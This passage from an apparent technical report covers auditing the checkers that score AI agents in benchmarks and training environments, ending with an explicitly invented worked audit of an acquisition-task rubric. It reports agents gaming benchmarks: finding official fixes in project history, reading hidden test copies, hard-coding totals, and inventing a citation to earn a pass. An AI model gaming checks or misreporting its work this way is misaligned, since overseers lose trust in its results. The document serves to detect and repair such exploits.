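| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **150** | **16** | **7** |

Overall, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval: 10% to 22%), though the exact percentage depends on the reviewer. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, individual reviewers' rates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. In one case, WebArena failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a simulated machine that had no battery data.

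The 16 rejections of correct work are 10.7% of the *failed* runs. The false negative rate is the share of *correct* attempts that the checker rejects, so it also depends on how many runs pass. Suppose 100 attempts produce 30 passes, all correct, and 70 failures. If 10.7% of the failures are correct work, the checker has rejected about 7.5 of 37.5 correct attempts, or 20%. With 70 passes and 30 failures, the rate would be about 4%.

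Dong and colleagues found no wrong failures in WorkArena, but they sampled only failures, so their study does not measure false positives. WorkArena's checker also accepted all 36 of Abrich's unrequested form entries, which shows that a checker can do well in an audit of failures and still do badly in an audit of passes.

The two models also identified fewer wrongly rejected runs when the researchers removed the screenshots. One identified 8 instead of 14, and the other 6 instead of 10. An auditor who reads only a text extract of a spreadsheet may similarly miss the checker's mistakes.

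These errors also affect anyone who uses an official checker to evaluate a new one. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that its verifier for computer-using agents appeared to have 28 false positives on OSWorld. In about 18 of them, the official checker had wrongly failed the run.

### Passes without the intended work

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. It calls a pass *unearned* if the run didn't solve the task as intended, and a *violation* if there is also evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the benchmark or misrepresented its work. Language models classified the runs.

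On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the researchers compared models from the same company on the tasks each had passed. Claude Fable 5 had violations on 36 of 49 tasks (73%), and its successor, Fable 5.1, had them on 4 of 36 (11%). GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 71 of 104 tasks (68%), and GPT-6 Astra had them on none of 96. Many of the violations involved finding the official fix in the project's history.

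Fable 5.1 failed 13 tasks that Fable 5 had passed, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of them. A leak can therefore make a model look more capable than it is. The researchers don't credit the newer models with better alignment, because access to the network and project history may have differed between the runs.

Violations are only part of the problem for training. On Agents' Last Exam, whose tasks include writing a technical description of an industrial robot, 10 of Fable 5's 21 passes in the comparison were unearned, but only two were violations. In most of the other eight, the checker accepted inadequate work and there was no clear evidence of deliberate exploitation. All ten unearned passes would earn the same reward. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the unearned share is about 28% to 68%.

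An agent on another benchmark received a pass it hadn't earned. It had retrieved only the introduction to an article about artworks, but it claimed that the article directly supported its answer and added a gallery number that wasn't in the retrieved text. Invented citations are a common risk in professional research, and a checker that sees only the finished memo could accept one in the same way.

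Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. For 34 runs, they agreed on whether the pass was earned, and for 31 they agreed on the finer distinction between violations and other unearned passes. The language models matched all 31 agreed labels, but these were presumably the easier cases. The researchers work for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in such audits.

In one task, the team's first repair blocked access to the project's history, which stopped the recorded exploit. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the team closed this second route, none of four more attempts reached the protected material. A builder who removes a gold output from a deal folder should therefore run new attempts as well as repeat the old exploit, because an email attachment may contain the same file.

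### What suppliers and labs have disclosed

Some labs also attack environments before using them. According to Luo and colleagues, Xiaomi's MiMo team uses a "hack agent" that tries known exploits and searches for new ones. Luo and colleagues also report that DeepSeek found agents looking for answers through unintended paths during production training, and restricted access to files and networks in response. They give no rate of undetected exploits for either lab.

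The most detailed disclosures here for law, finance and consulting are Handshake AI's banking labels and Mercor's error rates for its judge. Both come from benchmarks. Surge AI supplied expert prompts, rubrics and judgments for Meta's project, but Meta's researchers trained and tested the judge. This work shows that error rates can be measured, but not how thoroughly any supplier tests the private tasks it sells for training.

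Barber and Denain name Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing as sellers of environments. They report that customers pay partly for these companies' quality control, but don't describe how any of the four tests its checkers. Two founders said that exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as shared access. An exclusive task may have had no earlier customer to find its faults, so buyers still need test results even when the price is high.

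A buyer can ask the supplier how many wrong deliverables it submitted to the checker, what errors they contained, who confirmed those errors and how many the checker accepted. The buyer should also ask whether the supplier has changed the judge or rubric since the test, because the results may no longer apply if it has.

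## A worked audit of one checker for an acquisition task

The audit below is invented, including the companies, the figures and the checker's verdicts. It applies the tests described so far, in order, to one task that involves finance, law and consulting. The checker's flaws imitate ones researchers have found in real checkers, so its scores illustrate the method and don't show how good a typical checker is.

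### The task and its checker

A client wants to buy a company that makes pumps. The agent gets a folder with the share purchase agreement (the contract for the sale), the company's balance sheets, a file of court judgments, a market study and a note from the client's investment committee. The agent must calculate the final price in a spreadsheet, then write a memo that flags the agreement's risky clauses and recommends whether to proceed.

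The agreement sets a price of $80 million and adjusts it for the company's cash, debt and working capital on the closing date, 30 June. Working capital is roughly the company's inventory plus what customers owe it, minus what it owes suppliers. The expected amount under the agreement is $10.3 million, and the company has $9.1 million.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Price in the agreement | 80.0 |
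| Plus cash | 6.2 |
| Less debt | −14.5 |
| Less shortfall in working capital (10.3 − 9.1) | −1.2 |
| **Adjusted price** | **70.5** |

The committee will pay up to $72 million. Clause 9 of the agreement caps the seller's liability at $8 million and bars claims made more than 12 months after closing. Clause 12 requires the client to complete the purchase even if the pump company's largest customer objects to the new owner and leaves.

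The rubric has eight criteria:

1. The price is $70.5 million, within 1%.
2. The spreadsheet shows cash, debt and working capital separately.
3. The memo flags the $8 million cap and the 12-month deadline in clause 9.
4. The memo flags the obligation in clause 12.
5. The memo says that New York law governs the agreement.
6. The memo cites a relevant judgment from the research file.
7. The memo puts the pump market at about $340 million a year.
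8. The memo recommends whether to proceed and gives a reason.

An LLM judge reads the spreadsheet and memo and marks each criterion. A program then checks the saved state to confirm that both files are in the output folder. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes all nine tests and 0 otherwise.

This environment meets Abrich's six requirements except that the judge's verdicts can vary, so the auditor grades everything three times. A mutant counts as rejected only if it fails every time, and good work counts as accepted only if it passes every time.

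### Conditions, correct work and empty work

The auditor first writes down the postconditions and frame conditions without looking at the rubric. The agent must calculate the price from the 30 June balance sheet, using formulas a colleague can check. The memo must identify the serious risks, and its recommendation must follow from the evidence. The agent must leave the source files unchanged and send no messages.

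Comparing this list with the rubric already exposes two gaps. No criterion requires formulas, and the saved-state check doesn't look at the source files.

The folder should also state any convention that the checker will enforce. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, gives every agent a short set of house standards on matters such as the sign of a cost, but not the rubric. The judge can then test for a known convention instead of deciding whether an unusual one is acceptable.

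Next, the auditor submits the reference solution and three other correct ones:

- **A different layout:** the spreadsheet lists the deductions as positive amounts under the heading "less".
- **A short memo:** a one-page table replaces the paragraphs, and the price appears as $70,500,000.
- **An independent solution:** a professional who hasn't seen the rubric does the task from the original files. The price is the same, but the memo advises the client not to sign until the largest customer agrees to stay.

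The checker accepts all four. The independent solution also makes it unlikely that the $70.5 million is the rubric author's own mistake.

The checker rejects an empty attempt and an off-topic one, which is a good spreadsheet and memo about a different acquisition under New York law. But the off-topic attempt meets criteria 2, 5 and 8, so it would earn 38% if the reward were the fraction of criteria met. The benchmark by Poeltl and colleagues has a similar problem. They estimate that an agent could score around 50% by returning the input workbook unchanged, though it would not pass the task.

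### Twelve mutants

The auditor then makes twelve edited copies of the reference solution.

| Field | Edit | Times accepted, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Wrong sign: adds the working-capital shortfall ($72.9 million) | 0 |
| Finance | Hard-coded total: types in $70.5 million instead of calculating it | 3 |
| Finance | Stale period: uses working capital from 31 March ($71.2 million) | 3 |
| Finance | Errors that cancel: cash and debt both $2 million too low | 3 |
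| Law | Invented citation: cites a judgment that doesn't exist | 3 |
| Law | Wrong governing law: says Delaware | 0 |
| Law | Missing conjunct: gives the $8 million cap but not the deadline | 2 |
| Law | Altered extra clause: deletes clause 14 from the agreement itself | 3 |
| Consulting | Contradicted recommendation: advises against the deal because the price is "above the $72 million limit" | 3 |
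| Consulting | Unsupported market size: $17 billion | 0 |
| Harmless | Moves the section on clause 12 ahead of the one on clause 9 | 3 |
| Harmless | Deletes a warning about clause 12 that the summary repeats | 3 |

Two of the twelve edits are harmless and don't count toward the mutation score. The checker rejects three of the other ten, for a score of 30%. It accepts the stale figure because its 1% tolerance on $70.5 million is just over $0.7 million, which covers the difference between March and June.

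The finance errors have the most support in published rubrics. Poeltl and colleagues put a consistent sign convention in their highest importance category. They reject a total that the agent typed in, even if it is correct, because nobody can verify where it came from. They also require a source for each assumption, dated where the date matters, so a reviewer can tell whether it is out of date.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplied Handshake AI's 24 test tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 hardcoded most of the key values in its financial models. The paper considers this completely unacceptable in investment banking.

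The consulting errors are also based on examples from both benchmarks. In one of Poeltl and colleagues' tasks, an agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made its estimate of the market about 50 times too large. The $17 billion in the table is likewise 50 times the correct figure. Lau and colleagues describe agents that said a merger would raise earnings per share when, given the figures, it had to lower them.

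Published legal rubrics are more general. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice, groups its criteria under six headings, including the application of legal knowledge and compliance with professional norms. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) lists misstated rules and wrongly asserted outcomes among model errors. The wrong governing law is an example of a misstated rule. The altered clause is a contract version of Abrich's unrequested changes, and the missing conjunct reproduces the most common reason for undeserved credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs.

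A mutation score can overstate a judge's accuracy. For each of 109 criteria, Poeltl and colleagues made one clean example and one with a violation, and had their judge grade every example three times. The judge missed the violation in 3.4% of those gradings. On 12 real attempts by agents, which experts also marked, it missed 11.1% of the violations. The planted violations were deliberately unambiguous, and the judge considered only one criterion per example, whereas it works through the whole rubric when it grades a real attempt. An auditor should therefore grade mutants with the full rubric and include some with subtle violations.

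### Five metamorphic relations

For each relation, the auditor changes the folder or the deliverable and updates the rubric to match.

| Field | Change | Required result | Original checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Rename the pump company in every file | Still accepts the reference solution | Correct |
| Finance | Add $0.5 million to the debt | Accepts $70.0 million, rejects $70.5 million | Accepts both |
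| Law | Delete clause 12 from the agreement | Accepts a memo without the warning, rejects one that still has it | Accepts both |
| Consulting | Lower the committee's limit to $68 million | Accepts a memo advising against the deal, rejects one saying the price is within the limit | Accepts both |
| Any | Add "this memo meets every requirement" to the memo that names the wrong law | Still rejects it | Correct |

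The finance relation fails because of the same 1% tolerance. The legal relation reveals a new gap: a memo can warn about a term that isn't in the contract. Lawyers need to know when a term is absent. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026) tests models on real commercial agreements, and its reviewing lawyer wrote some questions so that "that is not in the agreement" could be the correct finding.

### A second judge

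A second judge, built on a different model and able to open every file in the folder, marks the same 18 deliverables (the four correct ones, the empty and off-topic attempts, and the twelve mutants). The judges disagree on three of their 144 verdicts, and an expert settles each one:

- The second judge looks for the invented judgment in the research file and correctly fails the memo.
- It notices that one memo omits the 12-month deadline and correctly fails that too.
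- It fails the spreadsheet with a different layout because the deductions are positive numbers, which is wrong.

Both judges accept the other five surviving mutants because nothing in the rubric rules them out. A second judge is good at exposing mistakes in applying a criterion, but it can't reveal a missing one. The stricter judge isn't always right, either. When Poeltl and colleagues regraded 303 attempts with a stronger model, that model was stricter in 60% of the disagreements, but they didn't ask experts to settle those cases.

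### A bounded search

The auditor gives an attacking model the rubric, the checker's code and 20 tries. In ten, it tries to pass without analysing the documents. In the other ten, it does the task but makes the work as poor as it can while still passing.

The auditor ignores any attack that merely copies $70.5 million from the rubric, since the policy won't have the rubric. Two other attacks succeed. One is a memo that flags all 31 clauses of the agreement as risky, which satisfies criteria 3 and 4 without identifying what matters. The other is a correct memo that includes ten pages copied from the market study.

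### Repairs, including one that fails

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| Stale figures and errors that cancel | Require the 30 June amounts, and a price within $0.05 million |
| Hard-coded total | A program adds $1 million to the debt in a copy of the spreadsheet and checks that the price falls by $1 million |
| Missing deadline | Split criterion 3 into two criteria |
| Invented citation | A program looks up each cited judgment in the research file |
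| Altered agreement | A program compares the content of every source file with the original, ignoring save dates |
| Every clause flagged | Add a criterion that the memo treats clauses 9 and 12 as the main risks |
| Warning about an absent term | Add a criterion that the memo attributes to the agreement only terms it contains |

The checker's failure on the contradictory memo is harder to fix. The reference solution recommends the deal, so the auditor first changes criterion 8 to "The memo recommends proceeding because the price is below the committee's limit". With this wording, the checker rejects the contradictory memo and accepts the reference solution, the memo with a different layout and the short memo.

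However, the repaired checker rejects the independent solution all three times. The memo in that solution gives sound advice, because clause 12 would oblige the client to buy a company that had just lost its largest customer. An auditor who reran only the reference solution would have approved the repair, and training would then have taught the policy to recommend the purchase regardless of the contract's terms.

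The auditor tries again with "The recommendation follows from the price, the committee's limit and the risks in the agreement". This version accepts all four correct solutions and still rejects the contradictory memo, but it leaves more to the judge's discretion.

The repairs would need more care if the reward were the fraction of criteria met. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which compares expert-written rubrics with model-generated ones, shows two difficulties. One financial analyst noticed that an answer giving only some starting revenues it had looked up would earn 12.4 points under a generated rubric and none under the expert's. Requiring the correct cash and debt figures could similarly reward a policy for copying numbers. Another analyst pointed out that the expert rubrics from two finance benchmarks give no credit for a step calculated correctly from an earlier wrong figure. In the pump example,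 an attempt with one wrong debt figure would fail both the criterion on amounts and the one on the price.

### Running everything again

The repaired checker has eleven criteria. It accepts the four correct solutions and the two harmless edits, rejects the empty and off-topic attempts, and satisfies all five relations. It also rejects all ten harmful mutants, which raises the mutation score from 30% to 100%.

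That score is too favourable, because the auditor designed the repairs around those ten mutants. Four new ones give a fairer test:

| New edit | Times accepted, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Takes the debt from the March balance sheet | 0 |
| Deletes a paragraph from the research file | 0 |
| Supports the right recommendation with a false claim that the market is growing by 12% a year | 1 |
| Gives the wrong year for the market study | 3 |

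The checker rejects only two of these, so its score on all 14 harmful mutants is 12/14, or 86%. A second search of 20 tries finds only the padded memo again. Those tries don't resemble the policy's own attempts, and even if they did, 20 would be too few under the 3/*n* bound to rule out an exploit that works in 10% of attempts.

### Which survivors should stop training

A builder who waits for a perfect checker will never train anything, so the auditor sorts the survivors by the harm they could do.

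| Decision | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block training | The error makes a figure, a legal statement or a recommendation wrong or impossible to verify, or it damages other files, or the same trick would work on many tasks | All seven original survivors; the memo that flags every clause |
| Train, but watch | The flaw makes the work worse but leaves the advice sound, or the checker accepts it only occasionally, and someone can measure it during training | The padded memo; the false growth rate |
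| Accept | A reader could correct the mistake without changing any decision, and making it saves the policy no work | The wrong year for the market study |

The rule is stricter in two cases. If the policy rarely solves the task, even an occasional undeserved pass should block training, because that pass then gets a very large advantage. A checker that rejects a common and valid approach should also go back for repair, as the first version of the new criterion 8 did.

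Each item on the watch list needs a measurement and a limit. For the padded memo, the builder could record the median memo length and pause training if it rises by half. For the false growth rate, an expert could read five passing memos every 25 steps and pause training if two contain a false reason. These limits are guesses that a builder should adjust after the first run.

Lau and colleagues use a simpler standard. They consider their checker good enough for training because it agreed with bankers on 88.2% of verdicts, above the bar of about 85% proposed in another study. They also trained two small models with it and found no reward hacking in the attempts they inspected. However, the better model scored only 0.14 out of 1 after training, so this is little evidence of how the checker would perform with a stronger model or a longer run. The 88.2% is also an average, so it gives a wrong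 font the same weight as a wrong price.

Their rubrics offer a better way to sort survivors. Each criterion has a weight from 1 for "nice to have" to 10 for "critical", and bankers confirmed that failing any critical criterion would make the work unfit to send to a client. An auditor can ask an expert whether each survivor would also make the work unfit to send. The decision rule is a judgement based on the training experiments described earlier and is untested.

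### What the audit costs

The independent solution takes more time than any other part of the audit. According to Vidgen and colleagues, experts estimated an average of 1.36 hours for a banking task, 2.40 for a legal one and 1.69 for a consulting one, which adds up to 5.45 hours for one of each. When other experts did 96 of the tasks, they took 1.37 hours on average instead of the estimated 1.70. Reducing the total in the same proportion gives 4.4 hours.

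The estimate below allows ten minutes for each mutant. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), evaluators took a median of 10.5 minutes on a task about contract terms that a change of control would trigger. The other times are assumptions.

| Expert work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Solve the task independently | 4.4 |
| State the conditions and prepare the other two correct solutions | 2.0 |
| Write and confirm 16 mutants | 2.7 |
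| Prepare the five relations | 1.0 |
| Review the judges' disagreements and the successful attacks | 1.0 |
| Repair the checker | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **12.6** |

At $150 an hour, this comes to $1,890. The audit also needs 241 gradings:

- 78 for the first round, which grades 26 deliverables three times each
- 18 for the second judge
- 40 for the two searches
- 15 to test the failed repair on the four correct solutions and the contradictory memo
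- 90 for the final round and the four new mutants

The gradings would cost about $99 at $0.41 each, which is what Dücker and colleagues' Gandalf cost on banking tasks with much longer rubrics. A checker that judges each criterion separately would make about 2,300 calls. An agent that opens the files would make many more, roughly 10,000 if it matched the 43 requests per banking task that Gandalf averaged with one model. Generating the 40 attacks would add about $24 if each cost as much as an average attempt in Dücker and colleagues' study.

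The total is about $2,000, which is the price of an expensive task but less than the cost of building one to the standard of the best benchmarks. BankerToolBench took more than 5,700 hours of bankers' time for 100 published tasks, or about 57 hours each. MBABench-2.0 took about 21 hours per task, including work on the rubric and judge.

If 50 acquisition tasks share a template, a builder can audit one in full and rely mainly on automated tests for the other 49, because most of the mutants, relations and repairs will carry over with new figures.
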